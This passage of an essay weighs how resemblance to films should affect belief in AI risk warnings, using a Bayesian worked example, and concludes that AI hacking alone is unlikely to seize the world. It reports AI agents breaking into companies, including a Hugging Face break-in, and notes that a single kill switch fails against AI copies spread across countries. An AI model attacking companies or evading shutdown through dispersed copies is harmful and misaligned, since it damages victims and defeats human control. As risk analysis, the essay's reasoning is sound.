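One mistake is to dismiss a danger because it resembles a film. People did this when they smiled at Reagan's question and when they laughed at the danger from asteroids. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, told MEL Magazine that the scientists who advised on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* in 1998 hoped to reduce this "giggle factor".

A resemblance to fiction can count against a warning, but only weakly. Suppose someone thinks a warning has a 20 per cent chance of being right, and that 30 per cent of false warnings resemble a film but only 10 per cent of true ones do, because screenwriters prefer exciting events to likely ones. Learning that the warning resembles a film should then lower its chance of being right to about 8 per cent. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false would raise the chance to about 45 per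 cent. The break-in at Hugging Face was at least that strong as evidence that AI agents could attack a company by themselves.

The opposite mistake is to believe in a danger because a film made it vivid. Someone who has just watched the Entity seize the world's missiles can picture that clearly, but the picture leaves out the officers, the safes and the second bunker. That picture can also lead governments to spend money in the wrong place. A "kill switch" for one central AI would do little against copies running in several countries under different customers' names.

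It would be reckless to dismiss AI break-ins and large-scale damage as science fiction, because AI systems have already broken into companies and people have already caused blackouts by hacking. When the claim is that an AI could rule the world by hacking alone, believing it too easily is the more likely mistake. Nothing comparable has happened, and even on screen, AIs that take over usually have missiles, robots or human followers.
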